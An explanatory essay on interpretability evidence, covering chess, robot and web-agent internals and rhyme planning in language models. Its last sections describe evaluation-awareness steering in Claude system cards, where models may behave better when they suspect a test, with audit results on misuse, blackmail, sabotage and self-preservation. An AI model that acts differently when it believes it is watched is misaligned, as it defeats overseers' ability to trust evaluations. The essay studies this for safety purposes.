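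The experiments support the claim that steering the network against a direction associated with caution makes it choose the correct move in most forgotten puzzles. They give weaker support to the claim that a single learned preference for safety normally causes the failure, and Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot describe how the network implements such a preference. A useful test would be puzzles where the winning move is quiet and the tempting mistake is a sacrifice. If the explanation is right, the last layer should rarely drop the correct move in these puzzles, and the same steering should make the network play them worse.

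### What is left of "the network looks ahead"?

The claim is still true of what happens inside the network on many hard puzzles, but it fails to predict what the network will play. Leela misses roughly 2,000 mates in two among the forgotten puzzles, although someone who knew only the 2024 results would reasonably expect it to find a mate in two.

The patching and ablation results show only that information about the follow-up raises the probability of the correct first move. That move may still not be the most probable one, because other factors also affect the output. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers changed the stored plan and checked whether the agent's moves followed the change, which is closer to testing whether the mechanism determines what the agent does.

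A more accurate wording would be: "On many hard tactical puzzles, this network uses information about its next move in the winning line, which makes the correct first move more likely, but other influences can outweigh it." The claim also has to specify the network, because the full engine can find nearly all the mates that the network alone misses. When Sandmann and colleagues let the search program examine up to 8 positions, it found the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with up to 2,048 positions, in 99.1%.

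### The case for behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as scientists study animals and people, by varying their surroundings and observing what they do. Their main target is the practice of judging agents by a single score. They say that a score $M$ does not identify a property $\varphi$ if two controllers $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ can have

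$$M(\pi_A)=M(\pi_B)\quad\text{but}\quad\varphi(\pi_A)\neq\varphi(\pi_B).$$

A behavioural test adds a measurement of the controllers' actions that differs whenever $\varphi$ does. For example, in work on simulated robots, a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or off scored as well as conventional ones. On a real robot, that way of moving could damage the hardware. The difference would be visible in the sequence of actions but not in the score.

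Cherep and colleagues also write that internal findings can support strong claims about causes within a network but are difficult to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments and tasks. They offer no experiment to support this, but Leela is a good example. Researchers had located the relevant squares and attention heads and confirmed their effects by intervention, yet the natural description, "it looks ahead," still gave the wrong prediction in thousands of positions. Sandmann and colleagues themselves write that finding circuits is not enough to predict behaviour.

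They reply that studying a network's internals can expose failures and suggest how to correct them. With Leela, this only partly answers the case for behavioural tests, because anyone with a set of puzzles could have seen the wrong moves and noticed that many of the missed solutions were sacrifices. But the internal work separated failures where the right move had appeared inside the network from failures where it had not, which look the same from outside. It also led to an intervention that corrected many failures of both kinds.

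Studying internals has a bigger advantage over testing when the tests never trigger the failure. An example is the language model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. But researchers had planted that behaviour and knew what to look for, so the example shows that internal evidence can reveal what tests miss, not that it usually will.

Cherep and colleagues call behavioural tests and internal study complementary, and suggest using the first to find a pattern and the second to explain it. The work on Leela went the other way, from a mechanism to the positions where Leela loses. Both directions are useful because testers see only a small sample of inputs, and internal evidence can help them choose which others to try. If two controllers acted identically on every possible input, the differences inside them would not matter for a claim about behaviour.

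### Which claims need both?

Some claims need only one kind of evidence. "The network solves 88.6% of these puzzles" needs a behavioral test, and "a probe can read the follow-up move from layer 12" needs a probe. "Leela chooses its moves by looking ahead" needs evidence about both behavior and internals, because it is true only if the network contains a look-ahead process and that process determines its moves. Researchers have to show that disrupting the process changes the chosen move, and then count how often the network follows the process in positions where caution or a preference for captures would favor a different move.

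Claims that a controller lacks an ability also need both behavioural and internal evidence. A network may play a wrong move even though it found the right one, but the right move appearing in an early layer's read-out is not enough to show that the network found it. If developers retrain Leela on sacrifices and want to say that this removed its excessive caution, better results on new puzzles would support the claim, but the network might only have memorised more sacrifices. The developers would also need to check whether the last layer still drops correct moves that earlier layers prefer.

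The warehouse engineers face the same problem. Even if their robot's network detects people reliably and uses that information to steer, another influence, such as a strong tendency to take the shortest route, could outweigh it. Before they claim that the robot avoids people, they need to test it with a person standing on the shortest route.

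## What has been shown inside robot policies and software agents?

A robot policy acts repeatedly, and each movement changes what its cameras see next. A chess network, by contrast, receives one fixed position and returns one move, so researchers can rerun the same position with a single change.

The best-studied large robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The result turns camera images and an instruction into movement as follows:

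1. An encoder cuts each image into patches and turns every patch into a vector. The words of the instruction become vectors too, and in some models so do the robot's joint positions.
2. Transformer layers pass information between these vectors, so the vector for "cup" can pick up information from the patches that show a cup.
3. The model outputs an action, typically seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper.
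4. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the process repeats.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing the third step. OpenVLA, an open-source model, outputs the action as a series of tokens, each standing for a small range of values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a second transformer called an action expert, which starts from random noise and refines it into the next 50 actions. In training, developers blend recorded actions $x_1$ with noise $x_0$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$, and the expert learns to predict $x_1-x_0$, the change from the noise to the actions.

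Causal tests are harder with robot policies than in chess. Actions are continuous, so researchers can't track the probability of a single right move, and the result can depend on the measure they choose. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, edited the activations of NVIDIA's vision-language-action model GR00T N1.5 to make it carry out a different task. The edits counted as successful 57.0% of the time when judged by action vectors, but 6.7% when judged by the hand's velocity. Feedback is another difficulty. Once an edit changes one movement, later movements differ partly because the robot is in a different position. Physical trials are also slow, so researchers run few of them. Even if something never happens in 24 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate reaches about 14%.

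### Two walking controllers

Small controllers avoid some of these problems. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose controller receives 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and sets six motors. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato trained such a controller, recorded 5,000 steps of running and grouped similar body states (*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, 2026). They used ten groups because that number made it easiest to predict which group would come next. The groups look like phases of a gait, such as flying through the air or landing on the front leg.

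Nine of the ten phases each usually led to one particular next phase. The tenth led about equally often back to the start of the cycle or into a longer cycle with an extra landing. Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple model of the controller's actions in each phase. The body's rotation speed had more influence on the motors in the runs that entered the longer cycle.

The paper says that the policy "internally acquires" these phases, but it analyses body states and actions, not activations, so its evidence is correlational and concerns the gait. Any steady run repeats itself, so the phases could appear even if nothing in the network represented them. An experiment could test whether rotation speed decides which cycle comes next by changing the value the network receives at the branching point and checking whether the next phase changes.

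Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did intervene on a controller's memory in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*. Their simulated humanoid is controlled by a network of 3,609 units with labels from a map of the fly nervous system. It completed 61 of 63 walking tests on slopes, stairs and rough ground. In 21 further tests, they reset the network's memory to zero before every action. The robot failed all 21, each within 1.3 seconds, whereas the intact controller had passed 19 of the same tests.

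This is causal evidence that the controller needs something the reset removes, but that may not be memory. Leaving out some detail, the units update by

$$h_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)h_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_tW+u_tB+b),$$

where $h_t$ is the carried state and $u_t$ the current input. Setting $h_t$ to zero erases the memory, but it also removes $h_tW$, the units' influence on one another, as Guan and colleagues point out. It probably weakens the motor signals as well. Since $\alpha$ is between 0.15 and 0.71, each unit keeps only that fraction of the value a steady input would build up. Replacing $h_t$ with the state from another moment in the gait would be a better control, because it would supply wrong information at normal strength.

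The same study also showed that the robot climbed stairs without seeing them, though someone watching might think otherwise. It received a blank depth image throughout, and feeding in three artificial depth patterns at 252 recorded moments did not change its actions at all. Both results are for one trained controller, and neither shows that fly-like wiring helps.

### Making a robot move lower or slower

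The first attempts to steer VLAs used word associations that the models retained from earlier training. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward step adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) checked which tokens each vector makes more likely. Although VLAs output only actions, many vectors promoted groups of related words, such as "slow", "slowest" and "calm". The team selected groups of these neurons and set their activations to a fixed high value while the robot ran.

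OpenVLA was tested in simulation on ten tasks, with ten runs per task. "Fast" groups produced hand movements 27.7% larger on average than "slow" groups. But the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so some settings showed practically no effect.

The team ran each condition ten times on a physical arm with π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5. Steering the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, while steering the "high" neurons or a fixed set of random neurons changed it little. In the speed test, steering the "slow" neurons had the intended effect, but steering the "fast" neurons did not. The team computed the steered actions in that test but had the robot carry out only the unsteered ones, so that the scenes were the same in every condition. This makes the comparison clean, but the result supports the claim that the network outputs smaller movements, not that the robot moves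 more slowly.

Buurmeijer and colleagues later used this method as a baseline for π0.5 and found a similar asymmetry. The method kept an object's lift below 10 cm in about 74% of simulated runs, but never raised it above 20 cm when that was the aim.

Their own method starts from a feature that the researcher specifies in advance, such as whether the robot will grasp a mug by the handle. They fit a linear probe that predicts the feature as $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$, where $x$ is the average of a layer's activations. If the prediction is above the allowed maximum, they add the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

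$$u=(\xi_{max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

This guarantees the probe's prediction but not the robot's behavior. The table shows how often π0.5 behaved as intended in 100 simulated runs per method for the bottle task and 50 physical runs for each of the other tasks.

| Intended behaviour | No change | Reworded prompt | Häon's method | Probe-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
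| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large effects on real hardware, but 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, and the team says the method does not guarantee safety. The results also don't establish what the direction represents. Unless the banana and the fork changed places between runs, the probe might have learned "reach left" rather than "choose the banana". Clipping the commanded movement also worked well for the limits on lifting, and it requires no access to the network's internals.

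### Features that warn of a failure

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of three VLAs to build a failure alarm. They named a feature only if a fact from a fixed list, such as "the gripper closes next", was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and checked the names on new runs. A simple classifier then predicted failure from the named features.

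The alarm was scored by AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For π0.5 in simulation, the named features scored 0.991 and the full activations 0.988, with false alarms in 3% and 6% of successful runs, respectively. On a physical robot, the named features scored only 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, and the uncertainty ranges included 0.5. The operator usually stopped a failing run after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect. A variant chosen in advance did better on the first task, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

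To test whether the policies act through these features, the team held individual features at a high value in simulation. For 12 of 14 movement features in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, holding the feature for movement in one direction *reduced* such movement from 36% of steps to 6%, while the share was 48% when random features were held instead. The π0.5 feature clearly affects movement, but using its name to steer the arm would have had the opposite of the intended effect.

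There is good evidence that the method detects most failures in these simulated tasks, but not that it explains why the robot failed. A language model turned the active features into a short diagnosis, which named the right kind of failure for only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA runs.

### Does it follow instructions?

A robot that puts soup in a basket when told to seems to follow instructions. Grant and colleagues tested whether five VLAs do so, as part of a study with more than 420,000 runs, nearly all of them simulated. In one test, they left the instruction blank. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with none on two sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The scene largely indicates what to do in the object tasks, but the goal tasks use the same scene for ten different goals.

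| Model | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | Not reported |

The instruction matters most when the scene is ambiguous, but how much it matters depends on the model and even on the version. Without an instruction, SmolVLA failed every object task, but a version trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, still solved 82% of the easy tasks there, compared with 85% with an instruction.

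A model can also use an instruction without understanding it. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. A probe could still tell the types of prompt apart with over 99% accuracy in every model, so the models encoded the prompt type even when it had little effect on behaviour. There is causal evidence from four of the five models, where editing the vision-language part at the instruction positions restored the right goal when there was no instruction. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

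In the study's best-known result, Grant and colleagues recorded activations while a robot did one task, then copied them into the action expert at every step while the robot faced a different scene. In π0.5, the movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time over 1,968 runs, excluding near ties. With random directions of the same size, they did so about 50% of the time, as expected by chance. On a physical arm, copying made the robot do the recorded task in all 26 runs for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when the tasks were swapped. The robot did that task in none of 49 runs without copying and one of 48 with random directions. When the team moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs, even when nothing was there.

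Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, but the copying experiment doesn't establish this. It overwrites layers close to the output with activations recorded when the object was in its old position. If a policy located the object and computed a path to it, those activations would contain the old path, and copying them would also send the arm to the old position. Without copying, the physical arm did go to the moved object. Better evidence for fixed coordinates comes from a behavioural benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite, in which slightly moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate to 38% at best.

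### Which instructions, and in which model?

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed instructions in more specific ways. They gave π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 altered instructions at 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. The altered instructions used synonyms or more general words, reversed directions, named objects that were not in the scene, or were blank. They then patched activations between the original and altered runs and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed.

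Both models reacted strongly to a missing instruction and to reversed directions, but neither reacted much to rewording or, more worryingly, to the names of absent objects. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how similar each layer's activations were before and after the change. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs produce similar activations in a layer, with 1 meaning the same pattern. In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions had some of the largest causal effects but left this pattern almost unchanged. They suggest that "left" and "right" have very similar representations, so a small shift between them can change the movement a lot. A researcher who looked only at similarity would have concluded that directions hardly affect the model. Wulff and Cangelosi did not clearly find this mismatch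 in π0.5.

Many of these effects are estimates from attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the result of a real patch. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the results of real patches on the layers checked. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and for reversed directions the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Claims about where π0.5 processes directions should therefore rest on the real patches.

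The claim "VLAs follow instructions" has to be narrowed to something like "On LIBERO's long tasks, reversing directions in the instruction strongly affects the movements that GR00T N1.7 predicts, but naming an absent object has little more effect than using a synonym." Even the narrower claim is only about how much the instruction influences the predictions. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a model that correctly went right when "left" was changed to "right" would count as wrong. To support the claim that the model follows instructions, researchers would need to run the robot with the reversed instruction and count how often it goes to the other plate.

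### The web agent that invents buttons

Software agents have the same feedback problem as robots, and their inputs vary even more. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step on a live website, the agent received a list of possible actions and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. When asked to find a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, although it could have clicked a link to the shop.

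A probe of the agent's internals could distinguish invented actions from valid ones, with an AUROC of 0.80, before the agent wrote its first word. The invented elements often had names like "Search" or "Explore", which suggests that the model had selected a strategy the page did not support. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This is good evidence that the direction affects the choice of action, though a valid action can still be useless for the task.

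The analysis did not explain why the model uses the wrong strategy. Aghzal and colleagues tried strengthening some attention heads and weakening some feed-forward layers, but the best combination fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions. Features from an existing sparse autoencoder mostly promoted unrelated words. Patching showed that the list of actions matters, but not which of its properties cause the model's errors. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so it could recover the element's name from the history even when the researchers corrupted the list.

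The team also lacked closely matched inputs for patching, because valid and invented actions usually come from different pages with different histories. When they made pairs by deleting the valid choice from the list, the agent invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs in each pair soon diverged.

The steering result also depends on the format of the prompt. When the researchers rewrote the same list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, a structured data format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction therefore partly reflects how this agent's prompt presents its choices, so a developer who changes the format would have to test it again.

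## When does new evidence strengthen a claim, and when does it narrow it?

Steering the web agent worked well when its prompt used JSON and much less well when the prompt used numbered text. The second result showed where the claim about steering stops holding, though the first result is still true. This limit matters only if someone meant the claim to cover other formats.

Passing a test inside a claim's scope strengthens the claim, provided the test could have failed. Success outside the scope allows a broader claim. A failure inside the scope means the claim is false as worded and needs narrowing, whereas a failure outside it only shows a case the claim can't be extended to. "Some language models plan their rhymes" can still be true however many other models rhyme without planning, but one such model refutes "All language models that rhyme plan their rhymes".

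### Testing a claim along each dimension

| Dimension of scope | Test that could extend the claim | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Network and version | Repeat the experiment on another model family, or on the next release | Further training changes the weights |
| Training seed | Retrain from other random starting points | One run may be a fluke, which is why the Sokoban team checked four more networks |
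| Size | Compare small and large models from one family | A mechanism may appear only in large models |
| Inputs | Use examples that nobody picked because the method worked on them, then new kinds of task | Published examples are often the clearest ones |
| Measured outcome | Measure the effect in a second way, preferably in behaviour | Success can depend on the measure, as with the edits to the robot policy GR00T N1.5 |
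| Intervention strength | Try a range of strengths, and the same range for the control | A weak edit can miss a real effect, and a strong one can disrupt the network |

Success along one dimension does not carry over to the others, and some dimensions are hard to test separately. Models of different sizes may also differ in their training, and few people can afford to retrain a large language model just to try another seed.

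Developers sometimes extend a claim to a new model mainly by argument, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 does with safety. (A system card is a developer's public report on a model's capabilities and safety tests.) Anthropic ran somewhat fewer alignment tests on Sonnet 4.6 than on the larger Claude Opus 4.6, but drew "similarly confident conclusions", partly because it had trained the two models in similar ways. The tests it did run support those conclusions. The similar training is weaker evidence, because the maze agents that shared a last stage of training could still prefer different objects.

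### "The model plans its rhymes"

A language model, which writes one token at a time, could produce a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could settle on a rhyme early and write towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes settles on the rhyme early.

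Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using sparse features, in this case 30 million of them. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

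The team then suppressed both features and added one for "green", intervening at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the end of the line, so that they suited "habit" instead. When the team injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

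If they injected each word once per poem, 70% means 35 cases out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. One of the printed successes ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", so the count may be slightly too high. Many of the "green" lines also don't rhyme with the line before. The injection test therefore shows that these features can control how a line ends, but the evidence that the model uses them this way when no one intervenes comes from tracing and suppression in a few poems.

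Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and a biased sample, since their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their evidence supports the claim that, in some couplets, features for a rhyme word at the line break influence how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes and ends the next line.

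### Does the line prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.) They require a plan to involve both forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, and backward planning, in which the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word. After "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin", but this is not backward planning if the model would have written "is" without that representation.

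The simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Strengthening those features in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, while strengthening random features did not help.

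To test whether the "accountant" features push the output towards "an" directly, the researchers strengthened those features again while holding all others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect passes through other features, such as those that promote saying "an".

For couplets, researchers wrote rules to find features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. They then reversed the features for the original sound and strengthened those for another. The 8B and 14B models often produced the new rhyme, and the 14B model did so about 40% of the time. Without this intervention, the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, so the result is good evidence of forward planning.

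To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the steered line and the original line, then let the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the steered line to set up the new rhyme, that line should have led to the rhyme more often than the original did, but both led to it about equally often. When the model finished the steered line without further steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. However, in a small minority of couplets, larger models had features that promoted a specific word shortly before it was due, such as "night" before "in the night".

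Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten families of rhymes. For each pair of families, they built a steering vector from the difference in average activations and added it at a single token at the end of the first line. In nearly all models, this produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

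They also had each model fill in the last word of the second line without seeing the first line, so it had no sign that it was completing a rhyme. In every model, the word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines led to their new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to their original one. The earlier words in the line therefore make the intended rhyme more likely.

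The two studies are probably compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, and its rhyme may have outweighed any weak hints in the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes such hints easier to detect. But a line that ends "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely even if the model selected it only a few words earlier. In four couplets from Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced 59% to 93% of the steering effect to two attention heads, which usually mattered most towards the end of the line. So there is good evidence that the last few words often prepare for the rhyme, but less evidence that the whole line does.

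Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", which is too strong a claim to base on 23 models from a few families. The last word of the first line was also the only position where their steering worked in all 23. Steering there resembles changing the word that the model has to rhyme with, which any model that can rhyme has to use at some point.

### Where is the rhyme kept?

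Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 open models from three families. Probes on activations at the line break predicted the coming rhyme increasingly well in larger models. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone, so the rhyme result does not just reflect information about later words that activations always contain.

They then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of poems whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". At one position, they replaced one poem's activations in every layer with the other poem's, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other poem's word. The table gives results for four models, with five pairs per model and 20 generated lines per pair.

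| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the ten models left out of the table exceeded 7% at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, the last word matters in the early layers, and the line break matters instead from around layer 30. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route redirected 57% of rhymes, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

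Patching the last word worked well in the other large models, so a general failure of the method can't explain the near-zero results at the line break. Those models can rhyme, and a probe can decode the rhyme at the line break, but they seem to get the rhyme from the original word.

Maar and colleagues had found that steering at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Two teams using different poems and main methods therefore agree about Gemma-3-27B, which considerably strengthens the claim for that model. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and lacks the mechanism. Both teams studied only the released models, so nobody knows whether Gemma-3-27B would develop the mechanism again if Google retrained it from another seed.

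### One claim becomes three

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the Claude result on four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using published transcoders. Jacopin split the claim into three parts:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break.
3. Features for the coming rhyme are active there before the model writes the line.

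The first part held in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. But the effect was largest at the end of the prompt, or in one case a token earlier, just before the model had to supply the rhyme word. Adding a random direction also tended to have its largest effect there, though that effect was much smaller. The result is compatible with pure improvisation, because pushing the model towards a word works best just before the model writes it. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 48% and 85%.

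Jacopin did not recover the other two parts. Features that promote the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than in the middle of a line, and adding features at the line break did not change the rhyme.

Most of these prompts ended just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the line break and had the models write the whole last line, 8,640 times. In one set of 720 lines, adding a feature for "around" made "around" the first word in 703 of them. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the original rhyme.

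The intervention raised the number of lines ending in the target sound from 21 to 38, but this apparent small effect on rhyme in this set came from lines that contained the injected word itself. Among lines without that word, the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin made this recount after seeing the data, but it shows how an intervention can inflate the measure used to judge it.

In the last test, which used no transcoder, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The rhyme changed to the other poem's sound in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

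Intervention strength mattered a lot. The best setting ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations, and Jacopin points out that Lindsey and colleagues don't report the strength they used. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one model, swapping the injected feature for another raised the word's probability from 3.5 times its baseline to 33,860 times. Even then, the probability was only 0.9%, so a large ratio can describe a small absolute effect.

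### Why the failures don't refute the Claude result

Most of Jacopin's experiments use models that are probably far smaller than the original's, transcoders with fewer features, and a different method for finding features. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced back to what had caused its last word. Jacopin looked for features whose output directions promote rhyming words, which tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately. In all seven combinations, these features were inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so "suppressing" them removed nothing the model was using.

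If an experiment fails after three such changes, any one of them could be the reason. The patching test removes two of them, because it needs neither a transcoder nor a choice of features. This makes it good evidence about Gemma 2 2B, but not direct evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To refute the original claim, researchers would need to show that it fails in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, for example by patching the line break in the same poems, which only Anthropic can easily do.

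A failed test sets a boundary on a claim only if it could have detected the effect in question. Jacopin reports that the smallest effects the whole-line tests could have detected ranged from 1.3% to 6.1% of lines. The tests therefore rule out an effect anywhere near 70% for the features, strengths and models tested.

The failures do refute broader claims. For example, the claim that large language models store the rhyme at the line break and use it from there is false of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, unless Ma and Rui's patching missed something. The table lists the claim each study supports.

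| Study | Effect on the claim | Permitted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Establishes it for one model | "In some couplets, features for a rhyme word at the line break influence how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes and ends the next line." |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Extends part of it to larger Qwen3 models | "In Qwen3 8B and 14B, features for a rhyme sound influence the last word, but there is little sign that the whole line prepares for it." |
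| Maar and colleagues | Extends a weaker version to many models | "In 23 open models, the words before a rhyme tend to favour it, and changing activations at the end of the first line can change the rhyme." |
| Ma and Rui | Narrows the location | "Of 14 open models, only Gemma-3-27B clearly relied on rhyme information at the line break." |
| Jacopin | Sets a boundary for small models | "In four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, no test found a plan for the rhyme at the line break." |

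"Plans" means something different in almost every row. All five studies would support the sentence "Language models can use an upcoming rhyme to choose earlier words, but how far ahead they do this and where they store the rhyme depend on the model."

### "The model behaves well in tests"

This safety claim can be true of every test and still be a poor guide to deployment, as the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests, and misbehaves at rate $r_{rec}$ in those and $r_{not}$ in the rest. The measured rate is

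$$r_{test}=a\,r_{rec}+(1-a)\,r_{not}.$$

As a made-up example, if the model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others, the measured rate is 1%. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate could be close to 10%. Developers can measure $r_{test}$ directly, but to estimate $a$ and $r_{not}$ they need to know when the model thinks it is being tested.

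Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test. For this reason, Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company as writing that it does not trust those results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. Internal evidence helps when a model may have recognised a test without writing so.

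Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two methods. The first, which Anthropic had also used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppresses a direction derived from contrasting prompts. One pair contrasts a statement that the assistant is being tested through a simulated conversation with a statement that it is talking with a user. The second method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A third model checks whether the descriptions mention being tested.

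Anthropic suppressed four such directions in Opus 4.6, one at a time, about as strongly as it could while keeping garbled or odd outputs negligible. As controls, it suppressed directions from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

In automated audits, where another model tries to draw out bad behaviour, suppressing the "testing versus conversation" direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The resulting rate was above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model mostly helped more with misuse and followed more harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, while self-preservation and unprompted deception of users increased less. Suppressing the other three directions or the controls had much smaller effects.

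Whichever direction the researchers suppressed, rates of blackmail, framing people for crimes, sabotaging research, sycophancy and cooperating with requests to deceive a user stayed near zero. Scores on biology questions did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding knowledge because it suspected a test.

The train sentences are a useful control because they show that suppressing any direction at random is not enough. But the effective direction could still carry a more general suspicion of the user as well as a belief about testing, and only one of four directions meant to capture similar things had a clear effect. Scrambled labels, as in the study of planted cues, would be a stricter control.

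### From the tests to deployment

Anthropic gives two explanations for the increase. One is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so it would help with misuse more often in deployment than the audits suggest. The other is that wondering whether a request is a test helps the model recognise misuse in general. It would then also wonder about suspicious requests from real users, and suppressing the direction would have removed a safeguard that normally works. Researchers could measure how active the direction is during real attempts at misuse. If it is as active there as in the audits, the second explanation becomes more likely.

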